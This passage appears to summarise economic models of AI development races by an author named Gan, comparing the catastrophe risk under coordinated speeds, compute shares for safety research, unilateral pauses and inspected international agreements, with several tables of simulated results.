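The first term comes from the monthly discount rate on future profits, 0.25 percent, multiplied by three because each company ignores the losses that a catastrophe would impose on the other two. The second comes from the contest for the prize. If the companies chose a common speed to maximise their joint profits, they would accept another month for a reduction of only 0.0025.

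If the developers all moved at the same speed, they would spend 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

Requiring every company to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety lowers the risk under racing only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the companies also coordinate their speed. The racing companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent. The real response would probably be weaker, because Gan leaves out the money that companies earn from customers during the race.

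The comparison also overstates the benefit of coordination, because reducing the risk to 4.1 percent requires a slowdown lasting years. If a foreign rival limits the delay to 12 months, the risk is still 47 percent when all developers move at the best common speed and devote the usual 5 percent to safety.

The contest's share of the possible reduction in risk depends on which cause of racing is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible reduction. If each company first takes full account of the harm its research does to the others, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. It falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

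These shares don't measure what drives real companies. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the simulated companies would use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research. Discounting and disregard for rivals' losses explain little of that 50 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest.

If one company slows to the coordinated speed by itself, it achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would. Its two rivals reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The White House Accord would not slow the race in this model, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Publishing all capability research immediately would slow the race, because no company could get ahead of the others, but it would also help foreign rivals.

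### How long a leader can pause alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) turns to a leading country and a rival six months behind. The rival advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows down as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant speeds,

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the amount of progress from copying divided by the amount from the rival's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead, or 12 months.

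In the full model, the leader can pause for 12.0 months before its rival overtakes it. This matches the AI Futures Project's guess because Gan chose the amount of copying to make it match. About 81 percent of the rival's initial progress would have to come from copying for both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time to be right.

The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe in either country. The rival races in every row except the last, where both countries pause. The first column of results covers the case where the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can protect the world. The second covers the case where the danger continues until both countries have completed it.

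| Policy | Danger ends with first country | Danger ends with second country |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader uses 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader keeps 50% for capabilities and uses 25% for safety | 57% | 99% |
| Leader can't use its newest models for research | 87% | 97% |
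| Leader slows to stay under a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months and work on safety | 7% | 79% |

A leader's pause looks very effective in the first column and nearly useless in the second. The difference depends on whether a country that finishes safely can then stop a careless one from causing a disaster, which is an unexplained assumption of the model.

The monthly risk limit does badly because the simulated company waits until it reaches the limit, then slows down near the end, when models are most dangerous and the rival can catch up. The safety-first plan also stays under the limit and, with no rival in the model, leaves a risk of 2 to 8 percent, so this result isn't a good argument against risk limits in general. A regulator would need to make companies prepare before they reach the limit.

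The leader's companies can't slow to the coordinated speed either. If they devoted only 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, the rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, they must use a constant share of at least about 0.85 percent. If they keep the usual 5 percent for safety, the safest constant share for capability research is about 2.5 percent, which still leaves a 57 percent risk in the first column.

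### Why more compute weakens an agreement

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing, so a country that begins to cheat later in the pause advances faster. If the leader keeps pausing, a rival that cheats from the start would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors who take ten months to notice cheating would therefore detect it before the rival caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

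Gan uses a simple game to estimate when inspections would become too expensive. On an arbitrary scale, a country gets 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. A government worried about the 68 percent of attempts that would succeed might demand much more inspection.

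As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. Both countries gain 1.5 from cooperation before paying for inspections. The inspections needed cost each country 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years, and stop being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving their cost extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Requiring the rival to match the leader's safety research extends the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and more valuable. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

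The agreement lasts for less time when the countries are closer in capability. If two equally capable countries regard a 12-month lead as decisive, it lasts 12.4 months, and if they regard a six-month lead as decisive, it can't begin. All these periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A. The result supports Forethought's preference for freezing the number of chips, since the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows.

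The dates mean little, because Gan did not base each country's gains and losses on evidence. They also depend on treating the rival's temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a rival that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

The dates change completely when the game uses the simulated risks. When a race carries an 80 percent risk, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, each country gains so little from cooperation that the agreement ends almost immediately.

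### Changing the inputs

The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent risk at full speed are easy to dispute. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate for extreme outcomes is 5 to 10 percent. The table shows several results with a takeoff period twice as long or a lower risk at full speed.

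| Result | 18 months, 75% risk | 36 months, 75% risk | 18 months, 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity below which both promises are impossible | 57% | 50% | 57% |
| Productivity at which the safety-first plan works | 69% | 59% | 69% |
| Five-year services lost under that plan | 13% | 43% | 13% |
| Risk if companies coordinate their speed | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Contest's average contribution to the risk from racing | 65% | 69% | 44% |
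| Rival's catch-up time after two years of joint pause | 5.7 months | 5.8 months | 5.7 months |

The first two rows don't change when the risk is lower because Gan lowers the monthly limit in proportion. The original limit would be easier to meet at the lower risk. A longer takeoff period can also change the best time to pause. A leader pausing alone for about a year then does best by starting in month 14.8 instead of immediately, and the remaining risk is 49 percent instead of 29 percent. The advice to pause at the start therefore depends partly on how quickly one expects danger to arrive.

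The competition results are less reliable at extreme parameter values. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no level of competition in the model makes companies choose the 50 percent research share it is meant to explain.

The productivity of safety research matters more than any of these inputs. At half the assumed productivity, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the monthly limit ends up 25 months behind its full-speed schedule, and at a quarter, 52 months behind. A rival could overtake it long before then. Fixed compute shares avoid that problem because the schedule no longer depends on what safety researchers discover, but the level of danger then depends on their discoveries instead.

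Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research might work, varying its productivity, how long its lessons stay useful and whether it speeds up capability research. Minimum compute shares lowered the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points, and so did a pause devoted to safety, by 21 to 68. The other two rules raised the risk in some versions. The effect of the monthly limit ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of the restriction on research models from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Moving computing power into safety research early is therefore the most robust option in these simulations, as long as the research achieves something.
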